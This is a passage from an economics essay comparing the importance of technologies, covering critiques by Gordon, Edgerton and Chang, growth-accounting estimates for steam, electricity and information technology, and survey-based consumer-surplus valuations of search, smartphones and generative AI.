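Mowshowitz uses dollars to compare technologies in one place. The AI model Claude estimated that microwaves have saved $4.5 trillion worth of time, while all cryptocurrencies together had a market value of about $2 trillion. The first figure measures a benefit to users and the second a price that holders hope to get. Even setting that difference aside, a ratio of 2.25 is only about a third of a level on a scale where each level is ten times the one below. Mowshowitz would multiply the microwave's figure several times over for its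 other benefits, which could bring the gap to a full level. The placement therefore depends on a multiplier that nobody has estimated, but critics can at least see what to dispute.

The scale is a poor basis for arithmetic, but it remains useful as shorthand. Two people who disagree about AI may discover that one expects an 8 and the other a 10, which helps clarify their disagreement.

### Gordon on the inventions of 1870 to 1970

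Some scholars think all such lists rank computing too high. The economist Robert Gordon argues that the inventions of the late nineteenth century mattered more. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first brought steam and railways. The second, between 1870 and 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, which took until about 1970 to have their full effect. The third began around 1960 and brought computers, the web and mobile phones.

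Gordon's case for the middle group relies on what daily life was like before it. In 1885, the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles carrying 35 tons of water. City horses dropped five to ten tons of manure per square mile every day. Many of the improvements could happen only once. Passenger travel got faster from 1830 until the Boeing 707 in 1958 and has not got faster since, and a house already at a comfortable temperature all year can't become much more comfortable.

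The Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* reports that Gordon asks audiences whether they would rather keep running water and indoor toilets but nothing invented after 2002, or keep everything invented since then, including the iPhone and Facebook, but give up running water and toilets. Audiences laugh because the answer is so obvious.

The choice favours plumbing because it compares the whole value of plumbing with only ten years of improvements in computing. Anyone who chooses plumbing keeps the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet as they were in 2002. A fairer question would be whether to give up running water or every computer since 1960, including the ones that run the waterworks. Many people would still choose water, but the decision would be harder.

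Gordon's ranking also looks more plausible because electricity came before computers. Computers need electricity, so anyone who imagines a world without electricity must imagine it without computers too. Fallows notes that semiconductors, the internet, the personal computer, radio and television all depend on electricity. Each new electrical invention makes electricity look more important, and the microprocessor will also look more important as people build more on it.

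The best reply to Gordon is that computing had been going for only about fifty years when he wrote, while electricity and the inventions that accompanied it took a hundred, by his own account, to have their main effects. Gordon answered that computing had run through its follow-up inventions faster, and that those since 2000 were mostly for entertainment and communication. *The Atlantic*'s panellists disagreed. Several argued that cheap computing speeds up invention in every other field, as steam and electricity had done, and the geneticist Eric Lander pointed out that the cost of sequencing DNA had fallen a millionfold in 12 years. Their optimism is slightly less convincing because each panellist thought the field they knew best was the most promising. But generative AI, which arrived a decade later and runs on the same line of chips, is a much bigger follow-up invention than Gordon expected.

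Gordon may still be right about the past. Greenstein (2016), reviewing Gordon's 2016 book, calls its history definitive and its forecast debatable. Someone can believe that plumbing has done more for people than computing has so far without believing that innovation is running out.

### Edgerton on old technologies in use

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton complains more generally that histories of technology tend to be histories of invention. They place each technology at the date when it was new and skip the decades when most people were using it. The German army of the Second World War still relied mainly on horses for transport, long after the invention of the lorry. Corrugated iron, which dates from the 1820s, housed huge numbers of people in the growing cities of the twentieth century, but it appears on none of the lists above. Edgerton wants historians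 to look at what people used and to judge each technology's importance against the alternatives they had.

Four of the top five achievements on the Academy's list were already well under way by 1914, according to a speaker at a forum reported in the National Academies' *The Past Half Century of Engineering* (2015). The engineers were asked about the whole century, and they mostly chose things that had been in use for most of it. A list that covers the past 30 years and gives marks for "wow" will favour newer technologies.

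Edgerton's approach doesn't necessarily count against computing, though. Kevin Werbach, one of the Wharton judges, put the number of mobile phone users at nearly three and a half billion in 2009, many of them in poor countries. That is as widespread as the use of most older technologies. Use is also an imperfect guide to importance. Builders use an enormous number of nails, for example, but could manage with screws or joints. Edgerton deals with this by comparing technologies with their alternatives, but that requires the kind of estimates Fogel made for railways, and such estimates exist for few of the technologies on these lists.

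### Chang on the washing machine

The economist Ha-Joon Chang argues in *23 Things They Don't Tell You About Capitalism* (2010) that the washing machine changed the world more than the internet did. Chang cites an American study from the 1940s in which an electric machine cut the time for a load of laundry from four hours to 41 minutes. Together with other appliances, piped water and electricity, the washing machine made it much easier for women to take paid jobs, which changed families and raised the value of educating girls. Chang also argues that the internet sped up communication less than the telegraph did. The telegraph cut the time to send a 300-word message across the Atlantic from about two weeks to under eight minutes, more than 2,500 times faster. The internet cut it from ten seconds by fax to two seconds, five times faster.

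The comparison with the fax is weak because speed is not the main thing the internet changed. A fax machine can send a page to a number you already know, but it can't search a library or let a stranger find your shop.

Chang's laundry figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the time saved on each load overstates the time saved each week. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan showed that American housewives with new appliances gained less free time than might be expected, because they washed clothes more often and took back work that commercial laundries and paid washerwomen had been doing.

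Chang credits the washing machine, but Gordon says nothing did more to liberate women than running water and indoor plumbing. An automatic washing machine needs both water and electricity, so the two economists are largely crediting different inventions with saving the same hours. Chang's argument is strongest if the washing machine stands for all of these technologies, but then it is close to Gordon's. The Academy's engineers, who were asked about quality of life, ranked household appliances 15th, two places below the internet.

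### Making a ranking checkable

These disputes would be easier to settle if panels showed their working. A panel can do that by fixing its criteria and entries before anyone votes, having each judge score every technology separately, and publishing the scores along with the weight of each criterion. A technology's total is then:

Total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

where the weights add up to 100%.

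Here are some invented scores out of ten for three technologies:

| | Visible effect on daily life | Efficiency | Further inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Mobile phone | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Microprocessor | 4 | 9 | 10 |

The next step is to change the weights and see whether the order changes. In this table, the other two criteria equally share the weight not given to daily life.

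| Weight on daily life | Internet | Mobile phone | Microprocessor | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 | 6.2 | 8.4 | Microprocessor, internet, phone |
| 33% | 8.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 | Internet, microprocessor, phone |
| 60% | 8.6 | 7.6 | 6.2 | Internet, phone, microprocessor |

The microprocessor comes first if daily life gets less than about 23% of the weight, and last if it gets more than about 44%. Two people who agree on every score could therefore rank it at opposite ends if they weight daily life differently. The internet, however, scores at least as well as the mobile phone on every criterion, so no choice of weights can put the phone ahead. A critic of that ordering would have to dispute the scores.

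The same kind of test works for judges and entries. Leaving out one judge at a time would have shown how much anaesthesia's place on *The Atlantic*'s list depended on a single supporter. Merging email into the internet, or splitting laptops from desktops, would show how much the ranking depends on how entries are defined. These tests don't make the scores correct, because judges who share a blind spot will give the same wrong answer under any weights. For some criteria, though, a panel can replace the judges' scores with data. For decades, economists have measured how much computers and communications equipment raised output per hour, and their estimates are better evidence on efficiency than a score out of ten.

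## Measuring the contribution to productivity growth

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much a technology has raised output per hour. The method splits growth into the contributions of labour, various kinds of capital and total factor productivity. It expresses each contribution in percentage points a year, so economists can compare steam engines with microchips. It suits equipment that firms buy, such as engines and computers, but it works much less well for smartphones and cloud computing.

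### The formula

A technology raises output per hour in two ways. Firms that use it give their workers more or better equipment, and firms that make it learn to produce more of it from the same labour and capital. Growth accounting adds the two together:

Contribution = (income share of the technology's capital × growth of that capital) + (output share of the industry that makes it × growth of that industry's total factor productivity)

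The income share is the fraction of national income that the equipment earns for its owners. It appears in the formula because competitive firms keep buying machines until the last one just pays for itself, so a machine's earnings indicate how much it adds to output. If computers earn 2% of national income, 1% more of them should raise output by about 0.02%. The output share is the total sales of the industry that makes the equipment, divided by GDP. To explain output per hour rather than total output, economists use growth in capital per hour worked.

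In an example with invented numbers, income from warehouse robots makes up 2% of a country's total income, and the number of robots per hour worked grows by 15% a year. Using robots therefore adds 2% × 15% = 0.30 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. The robot makers' sales equal 1% of GDP and their total factor productivity grows by 10% a year, which adds another 0.10 points. The total is 0.40 points, which is a fifth of the growth in output per hour if output per hour grows by 2% a year.

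When robots were new, they might have been improving and spreading at the same rates while their shares of income and output were only a twentieth as large. They would then have contributed 0.02 points, too little to notice. A technology can improve very fast and still add little to national growth while few firms own it.

The 0.40 points are a gross figure, because without robots the warehouses would have spent some of the money on forklifts. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, shows that Fogel's social saving corresponds to the productivity term alone, since it assumes the money would have earned the same return elsewhere. On that assumption, the robots' contribution would be 0.10 points instead of 0.40. The true net contribution probably lies between the two, because the alternative investments would have earned a return, but a lower one.

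### Steam, electricity and computing

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied the formula to three technologies, each in the leading economy of its day. The figures for information technology (computers, software and communications equipment) come from work by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points a year | Share of growth in output per person |
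|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.008 | 4% |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.012 | 2% |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| | 1919–1929 only | 0.98 | 47% |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30% |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 55% |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

Steam contributed almost nothing to productivity growth during the years that most people think of as the industrial revolution. In 1830 British water wheels still supplied as much power as steam engines, and they remained cheaper for many uses. Railways account for 0.21 of the 0.26 points for 1830 to 1860. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) extends the estimates to 1910 and finds that steam contributed most from 1850 to 1870, at 0.38 points a year. That period began more than eighty years after James Watt patented his engine, and steam's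 contribution was still little more than half of what information technology contributed from 1974 to 1990.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Crafts thought the real puzzle was why anyone had expected more. Computer hardware earned only 1% of American income between 1974 and 1990, but its stock grew by 29% a year, so hardware alone added 0.29 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The stock of British steam engines had grown by 5% or 6% a year. Computing's contribution was therefore already large by historical standards well before 1995. Overall productivity growth was disappointing because everything else contributed so little.

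This conclusion depends on counting software and communications equipment, which most studies before Oliner and Sichel's left out. Without them, information technology's figure for 1974 to 1990 falls from 0.69 to 0.46, below electricity's 0.56. Including them seems fair because the electricity figure covers power stations as well as motors. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) has since strengthened the case by lowering the estimates for electricity to 0.10 points a year for 1899 to 1919 and 0.37 for the 1920s. It puts information technology at 0.77 for 1974 to 1995.

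### Adjusting prices for quality

To measure how fast the stock of computers has grown, statisticians divide spending on computers by a price index, which has to account for improvements in quality. Suppose this year's $1,000 laptop is twice as powerful as last year's. An index that compares price tags shows no change. A hedonic index uses the prices of many models to estimate how much buyers pay for speed, memory and other features, and it might show that the price of a given amount of computing has halved. The same spending then counts as twice as many computers, which raises both terms of the formula.

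Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, point out that no consistent hedonic indices exist for steam engines or electrical equipment. Some of computing's lead could therefore be due to better statistics. Crafts estimated how much by comparing the United States with Britain, where statisticians still measured computer prices by traditional methods. Between 1979 and 1989, computer prices fell 7.3 percentage points a year faster in the American figures than in the British ones. On that basis, the hedonic indices add a little under 0.2 points a year to the contribution of information technology. Without them, information technology would have contributed about 0.5 points a year from 1974 to 1990, far more than steam and about as much as the original estimate for electricity.

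Improving the figures for the older technologies would be better than making the computing figures worse. Crafts measured steam capital in horsepower, which captures the most important improvement in engines. The yearly cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill fell from about £20 in 1830 to £4 in 1910, a drop of 80% in eighty years. Computer prices fell by about 22% a year between 1974 and 1995, according to Crafts and Woltjer, and at that rate an 80% drop takes about seven years. Allowing for better valves and boilers would not make up for such a large difference.

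Electric motors are harder to judge. Harald Edquist built a hedonic index for Swedish motors that adjusts for their speed, power and voltage, and found that prices fell by 4.8% a year in the 1920s relative to other producer prices. Measured with that index, output per worker in the Swedish electrical machinery industry grew by 12% a year. In the American statistics, total factor productivity in the same industry grew by only 3.5% a year, more slowly than in manufacturing as a whole, which Edquist and Henrekson find puzzling.

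The American figure may well be too low, but correcting it would hardly change the comparison. The industry's sales were 0.8% of output, so even productivity growth of 10% a year would raise its contribution only from 0.03 to 0.08 percentage points.

### Chips, computers, software and networks

"Information technology" combines several of the technologies that people want to compare. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) separates them for American businesses outside farming.

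| Percentage points a year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using computers | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Using software | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Using communications equipment | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Making semiconductors | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Making computers | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Making software | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Making communications equipment | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
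| Total (rounded separately) | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

Growth in output per hour nearly doubled after 1995, and information technology accounts for about half of the increase. The chip makers' contribution rose more than any other. Until 1993, the semiconductor industry took about three years to shrink the smallest features on a chip by 30%, which halves the area they take up. Over the next ten years it took less than two. Chip prices therefore fell faster, which made computers cheaper, and firms bought more of them.

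The row for semiconductors is therefore a poor estimate of what the microprocessor contributed. It leaves out the effect of cheap chips on the use of computers, software and networks, but it includes memory and other kinds of chip. Without microprocessors, the economy would also lose the contributions in most of the other rows. The internet has no row of its own, and its effects are spread across communications equipment, software and the productivity of the firms that use it.

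Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh found a similar pattern but lower figures, with information technology contributing 1.07 percentage points a year from 1995 to 1998. Their figures are lower mainly because they include the services of household goods such as cars in national income, which reduces the share earned by computers. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) finds that information technology accounted for more than half of the rise in capital's contribution to American growth after 1995, with computers accounting for the largest part.

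After 2004 the contribution fell by more than half, partly because companies moved production abroad. Between 2000 and 2012, the share of American business output that came from computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70%, largely for this reason. When a chip factory moves from Texas to Taiwan, the United States loses the contribution from making chips, even if the chips keep improving and Americans keep using them. If a comparison of technologies relies on one country's growth accounts, such moves will look like changes in the technology.

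The official price statistics exaggerated the slowdown. The producer price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year from the late 1990s to 2007, but barely fell in 2012. Byrne and colleagues noticed that Intel had often stopped cutting the list prices of older chips when better ones came out, so list prices probably no longer matched what customers paid. They built a hedonic index from launch prices only. The Federal Reserve adopted it, and the Federal Reserve's index shows prices falling by 36% a year between 2006 and 2011. The table uses the Federal Reserve's prices, so the producer price index did not cause the slowdown it shows.

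The newest official accounts, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BEA, 2026), break down growth in total output for the whole economy. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those in the table, but they show how the mix has changed. Between 1997 to 2021 and 2021 to 2024, the annual contribution from using computer hardware fell from 0.13 to 0.04 percentage points and the contribution from communications equipment fell from 0.10 to 0.06, while the contribution from software rose from 0.19 to 0.29. Software contributed nearly three times as much as the other two combined in the later period, although three years of recovery from a pandemic is a short period to judge by.

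*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) attributes even more to software. American output per hour grew by 2% a year between 2017 and 2024, and the paper estimates that half of this growth came from making and using software, including the research behind it. It interprets this as a sign that AI is already visible in the productivity statistics. That seems premature, because the estimate covers all software, and most of what firms bought in those years had little to do with AI. The official figures cannot show how much of the growth came from AI, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics captures AI only implicitly, as part of the software that firms use (Redmond, 2026, *AI and the rise of software investment*).

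Bontadini and colleagues point out that software is already about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that steam took about a century to reach. If AI works by improving software, its contribution could become noticeable sooner than steam's did, because the formula multiplies each year's improvement by a larger share.

The results also depend on what statisticians count as capital. Most estimates once left out software, and they still leave out the data that firms collect for their own use. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* finds that including such data raises the contribution of IT-related capital by about a third.

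### Spillovers

The formula assumes that the owners of equipment receive everything it adds to output, but often they don't. When one factory finds a better way to arrange its electric motors, others can copy the layout for free. Economists call such gains spillovers. They are counted in the total factor productivity of the industries that use the technology, mixed with every other improvement there.

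Electricity's position in the comparison depends heavily on productivity gains in the factories that used it. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.5% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the 1920s. Paul David and Gavin Wright found that productivity growth sped up more in industries that had done more to give each machine its own motor. Their results imply that the switch to individual motors added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing productivity growth.

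Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so Crafts credited electricity with 0.7 points of national growth from this source, out of the 0.98 for the decade. But well-run industries may have been quicker both to install motors and to improve in other ways, in which case the estimate is too high. Crafts and Woltjer allow only about 0.2 points for the same effect and say economists have no generally agreed method for measuring it.

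Productivity growth in the industries that used steam most gives an upper limit on steam's contribution. In cotton, wool and iron, growth in total factor productivity added 0.22 percentage points a year to British growth between 1780 and 1860. Even if steam caused all of it, which is very unlikely, steam's total contribution from 1830 to 1860 would be about 0.48 points a year, still less than information technology contributed before 1995.

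The estimates for information technology exclude spillovers. Stiroh looked for them across American industries between 1974 and 1991 and detected no effect of computer investment on total factor productivity. In the figures from Byrne and colleagues, total factor productivity outside the industries that make information technology added 0.13 points a year before 1995, 0.90 points between 1995 and 2004, and 0.06 points afterwards. If computers caused half of the increase after 1995, they contributed nearly 1.9 points a year between 1995 and 2004 instead of 1.5.

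Some evidence suggests that computers caused part of the jump in American productivity growth in the late 1990s. Retailing, wholesaling and finance, which all use computers heavily, accounted for most of the gap between American and European productivity growth in those years. But European shops and banks could buy the same computers, and Europe had no comparable boom. Edquist and Henrekson suggest that American institutions made it easier to take advantage of the technology. Whatever the explanation, buying computers was not enough to produce the boom, so it would be wrong to credit computers with the whole jump.

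### Cloud computing

When a retailer buys a server, the purchase counts as investment and the server becomes part of the retailer's capital. When the retailer rents the same server from Amazon, the payment counts as a purchased service, like cleaning, and the server counts as capital in Amazon's industry. The national accounts still include the server if it is in the country. But the retailer now appears to use less technology, so a study that ranks industries by their computer capital could easily rank a heavy user of the cloud too low.

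Sharing servers also complicates the measurement. Suppose ten firms own ten servers each, and each server is busy a tenth of the time. A cloud provider could do the same work with 20 servers, each busy half the time. The country needs 80 fewer servers, so the capital term of the formula falls even though the firms get as much computing as before. The saving should show up as higher total factor productivity at the provider, but only if statisticians correctly measure how much cheaper computing has become for the customer.

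The category closest to cloud computing in the BEA accounts is data processing, internet publishing and other information services. Between 1997 and 2024, it contributed 0.10 percentage points a year to American economic growth, which averaged 2.33 percent. More than half of that contribution came from the industry's investment in capital. The category is too broad to give an estimate for the cloud because it also covers online publishers. Its contribution excludes any productivity gains among the cloud's customers.

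### Smartphones

Growth accounting attributes little productivity growth to smartphones because households buy most of them. A phone that a company buys for its staff counts as capital, like other communications equipment, but one that someone buys for themselves counts as consumption and adds nothing to the capital term. If the owner answers work emails on it, their employer may produce more, but growth accounting records the gain as total factor productivity, without attributing it to the phone.

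The other term of the formula adds little in the United States, because most of the phones that Americans use are made abroad. According to Edquist and Henrekson, productivity grew extremely fast among makers of communications equipment in Finland and Sweden in the late 1990s. An ordinary mobile phone could therefore contribute to growth in Finland, where it was made, but not in the country where its owner lived.

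Jorgenson and Stiroh's treatment of household goods offers a partial solution. They count durable goods such as cars and home computers as capital that provides a service to its owner each year, and add the value of that service to national income. Economists could treat smartphones the same way. But this approach values the service at roughly what it would cost to rent the phone. If a $900 phone lasts three years, the estimate is about $300 a year, plus interest, even if its owner would refuse $3,000 to give it up.

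## Measuring the value to users

Consumer surplus is the value users get from a good beyond what they pay for it, and growth accounting leaves it out. Someone who would pay up to $100 for a pair of shoes and buys them for $70 has a surplus of $30. The surplus can't be calculated from prices alone, and many digital services have no price at all. To measure it, a group of economists led by Erik Brynjolfsson, now at Stanford, has spent the past ten years offering people money to give up goods and services.

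### Free services in the national accounts

GDP values goods and services at their prices, so a free web search adds nothing to it. Free services earn advertising revenue, but what advertisers pay for a user's attention is a poor guide to how much the user gains. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) points out that the information sector made up 4% to 5% of American GDP in 2016, about the same as 35 years earlier.

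GDP can even fall while users gain. Brynjolfsson (2025) gives the example of photography in *GDP-B*, a talk about a proposed measure in which the B stands for benefits. People took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price of a photo fell from about 50 cents to nothing. Most of the spending on film and developing disappeared from GDP. Sales of digital cameras then fell from 121 million in 2010 to 8 million in 2023, because people already had cameras in their phones.

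### From cash offers to a dollar figure

The experiments measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up a good for a set time. Each participant gets one randomly chosen offer, such as $20 to go without AI tools for a month, and says yes or no. The share of people who refuse at each price traces out a demand curve. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* reports the results of a survey of American AI users at the end of 2024.

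| Offer for one month | Share who would rather keep AI |
|---|---|
| $1 | 56% |
| $3 | 51% |
| $7 | 47% |
| $20 | 42% |
| $55 | 28% |
| $150 | 28% |
| $400 | 12% |

The median is the offer that half of users would accept, here a little over $3. The mean is the area under the curve. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of $98, which matches the average Collis reports. About half of that area lies above $150, and that half comes entirely from the 28% of users who would refuse $150.

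In practice, economists fit a smooth curve, usually a logit:

Probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln offer))

They choose *a* and *b* to match the answers as closely as possible. The median is then e^(−a/b), and the mean is the area under the curve of refusals, from zero up to the highest offer in the survey. For a service that people give up for a month, the last step is:

Total surplus per year = mean × number of users × 12

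### The 2017 experiments

In the summers of 2016 and 2017, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers asked American internet users whether they would give up a whole category of digital services for a year in exchange for a hypothetical sum of money. They collected almost 65,000 answers.

| Category | Median for one year, 2017 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | $13,947–22,080 |
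| Email | $8,414 | $6,886–10,218 |
| Maps | $3,648 | $2,687–5,051 |
| Video | $1,173 | $940–1,490 |
| Online shopping | $842 | $700–1,020 |
| Social media | $322 | $240–432 |
| Music | $168 | $129–217 |
| Messaging | $155 | $114–210 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the top figures are so high because many people need search and email for their jobs, and because anyone who gives up the entire category can't switch to another search engine. The national accounts can miss much of a service's value even when people pay for it. A video streaming subscriber spent perhaps $120 to $240 a year, and the median surplus from video was five to ten times that.

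The order may not hold elsewhere. Economics Observatory's *How do free digital products affect prices and living standards?* cites a British study in which the median value was £3,500 a year for personal email and £1,500 for search.

### The value of generative AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar tools. They asked American users whether they would give up all of these tools for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500.

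| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Mean per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The number of users comes from a separate survey. Multiplying $124.50 per user per month by 115.3 million users and 12 months gives an annual total of $172 billion for March 2026. A tracker run by the same group, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. More people were using AI by then, but the value per user had fallen slightly, perhaps because new users are less keen than those who signed up earlier.

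A quarter of the respondents in March had access to a paid subscription. The smallest payment they would accept to stop using the service is already net of the fee, so the fee does not need to be subtracted, because someone who stops using a paid service also saves the fee.

The mean is about eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for less than $12, while 12% would refuse $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that frequency of use was the best predictor of value, and that the median was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. The median is the better measure of what AI is worth to a typical user, but calculating the total benefit requires the mean. Between the two surveys, the median more than tripled while the mean rose by 27%, so AI was becoming more valuable to ordinary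 users as well as enthusiasts.

The mean also depends on the highest offer. The published mean and median imply that *b* is about 0.41, and whenever *b* is below 1, the area under the curve grows without limit as the highest offer rises. Extending the same curve to $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200 and the total to nearly $280 billion. These figures may be too high, because the curve implies that about 18% of users would refuse $500, when only 12% did. Still, the $172 billion is the surplus from AI with each person's monthly value capped at $500, which makes it a cautious estimate.

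### The innovators' share

Consumer surplus leaves out the gains of the companies that make a technology. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) suggests that this omission is usually small. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profit margins in American businesses from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of the benefit of innovation became extra profit. Innovators captured about 7% of the gains in the first year, and competition then eroded their share by about 20% a year. Over the life of an innovation they kept 2.2% of the gains, with estimates ranging from 1.3% to 3.3%. Later papers often round this up to 3%.

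The 2.2% covers only profits above a normal return on investment. By this definition, a company that spends a billion dollars on research and earns back the billion plus a normal return has captured nothing.

Collis estimates that users received about 93% of the gains from generative AI in 2024, by comparing a surplus of $97 billion with company revenue of about $7 billion. Nordhaus's result instead measures companies' share by their profit. Companies had to pay for chips, electricity and staff out of their revenue, so their share in Nordhaus's sense must have been well below 7%. The 93% also depends on the survey's cap of $400.

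### Why the figures for AI and search cannot be ranked

The monthly median for AI, multiplied by twelve, is about $138, and the yearly median for search was $17,530. The two surveys differ in too many ways to conclude from these figures that search is worth over a hundred times as much as AI to a typical user.

The first problem is that the payment people require to give up a technology may not rise in proportion to the period, because they can put off some tasks for a month that they couldn't put off for a year. The median payment for a month without Facebook was 4.5 times the payment for a week, which is close to proportional, but the same may not hold for a year without search. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect that people would require more than twelve times the monthly payment to go without AI for a year.

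The offers also differed. The highest offer for AI was $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, which is about a third of the median for search. The survey could not have located the AI median if half of users had refused that offer, but the median was far below it, so the cap affects the mean much more. Comparing the AI mean with the search median would add another mismatch, because the AI mean is much higher than the AI median.

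Substitutes probably matter most. Someone who gives up AI can still use a search engine, but someone who gave up search engines in 2017 had no chatbot to ask instead. If the 2017 question were repeated today, respondents might well put a lower value on search engines because AI now exists, even if search engines had not got any worse. Search engines also now show AI-generated answers, which respondents may not have thought of as AI.

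A fair comparison would ask the same people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI, search, and both at once, with the same offers and for the same period. The difference between the joint figure and the sum of the separate ones would show how far AI and search replace each other.

### Smartphones and home internet

The 2019 paper does include one exercise that puts several of the technologies on a single scale. Participants saw short lists of losses, such as a year without a smartphone or a year on $1,000 less income, and picked the best and worst from each list. Repeating this with many lists produces a ranking, and the income losses act as price markers. The losses came out in this order, starting with the worst:

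1. No toilets at home
2. Earning $20,000 less
3. Earning $10,000 less
4. Earning $5,000 less
5. No internet
6. No personal computers
7. Earning $1,000 less
8. Not meeting friends in person
9. No televisions at home
10. No search engines
11. No email
12. No smartphone
13. Earning $500 less

In the ranking exercise, the internet and the personal computer were each worth between $1,000 and $5,000 a year, and the smartphone between $500 and $1,000. Search engines were worth less than $1,000, compared with $17,530 when people were offered cash to give them up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that the ranking exercise is closer to asking what people would pay, which is usually less than what they would accept, especially for things they are used to getting free. The values from the two methods were closely correlated (0.91), so the order of the technologies looks fairly reliable, but the dollar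 amounts could be off by a factor of nearly twenty.

More recent surveys value the smartphone much more highly. *GDP-B* (Nguyen, 2025) estimates the surplus at $1,245 a month for a smartphone and $506 for a computer. In the same project's preliminary results, mobile internet, home wifi, computers and smartphones had some of the highest median values among about 250 goods, behind electricity and running water. ChatGPT's median was $25 a month, which Brynjolfsson compares to the value of eating bananas or going to the museum.

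Because people pay for home internet, economists can also use market data to measure its value. If households keep their broadband when the price rises, it must be worth more to them than the old price. *The Liftoff of Consumer Benefits from the Broadband Revolution* estimates that a 1% price rise cut demand by 1.5% in 2005 but by only 0.7% in 2008, and that American households gained about $32 billion a year from broadband by 2008. That is less than a fifth of the March 2026 figure for AI, but again the two numbers shouldn't be ranked. Households without broadband could still use dial-up, the broadband figure is in dollars from eighteen years earlier, and it is based on what people paid rather than what they would accept to give up the service.

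Other economists have estimated how fast these benefits grow. Byrne and Corrado estimate that, once the value of the services is included, innovations in delivering digital content to consumers added about 0.6 percentage points a year to American growth in the decade to 2017. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, estimate that improvements in smartphones alone added 0.63 points a year and that Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11. In the growth accounts, information technology contributed 0.64 points a year from 2004 to 2012, so the gains missing from the accounts may be about as large as those included.

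### Hypothetical answers

The obvious objection is that people don't have to act on what they say. A person who claims to need $17,530 to give up search might accept much less if offered real money.

Researchers tested this with Facebook. They told participants that they would pick one person in 200 at random and, if that person had agreed to give up Facebook for a month, pay them after checking that they had done so. The median amount people wanted for the month was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, although the confidence intervals were too wide to show a real fall. According to Collis, valuations with real money were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones. The published figures also suggest that valuations are higher with real money. At $37.76 a month, Facebook alone was worth about $453 a year, more than the $322 that people hypothetically wanted for giving up all social media, including Facebook.

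So hypothetical answers can be too low as well as too high. Real-money tests are hard to extend to search or AI, because checking that somebody has avoided every search engine for a year is much harder than checking one Facebook account. A partial solution is to ask people to rank a set of goods, then use Facebook's real-money value to convert the ranking into dollars. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues did this with nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries and found that ten popular digital goods were worth over $2.5 trillion a year, about 6% of those countries' combined GDP.

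Another reply is that changes are more reliable than levels, because a bias that affects both years in the same way cancels out. Coyle and Nguyen (2023), in *Free Digital Products and Aggregate Economic Measurement*, provide some support for this. They surveyed people in Britain before and during the Covid lockdowns, and the values people stated for many services moved in plausible directions. But the early figures for AI vary a great deal. A small survey in December 2024 found a median of $0.52 a month for all AI tools, Collis's survey at about the same time implies roughly $3, and the $25 for ChatGPT alone comes from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025. ChatGPT alone should be worth no more to a user than all AI tools together. While estimates differ this much, a change of a few dollars between two surveys is weak evidence that the value to users has changed.

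### Adding up goods that depend on one another

The eight medians for 2017 sum to about $32,000 a year. Strictly, medians can't be added this way, but a bigger problem is that each respondent considered losing one category and keeping the other seven. People who lost email could have used messaging apps, so losing both would have left them much worse off than the separate answers suggest. For complements, such as smartphones and mobile maps, adding the separate values overstates the total, as it did with processors and networks.

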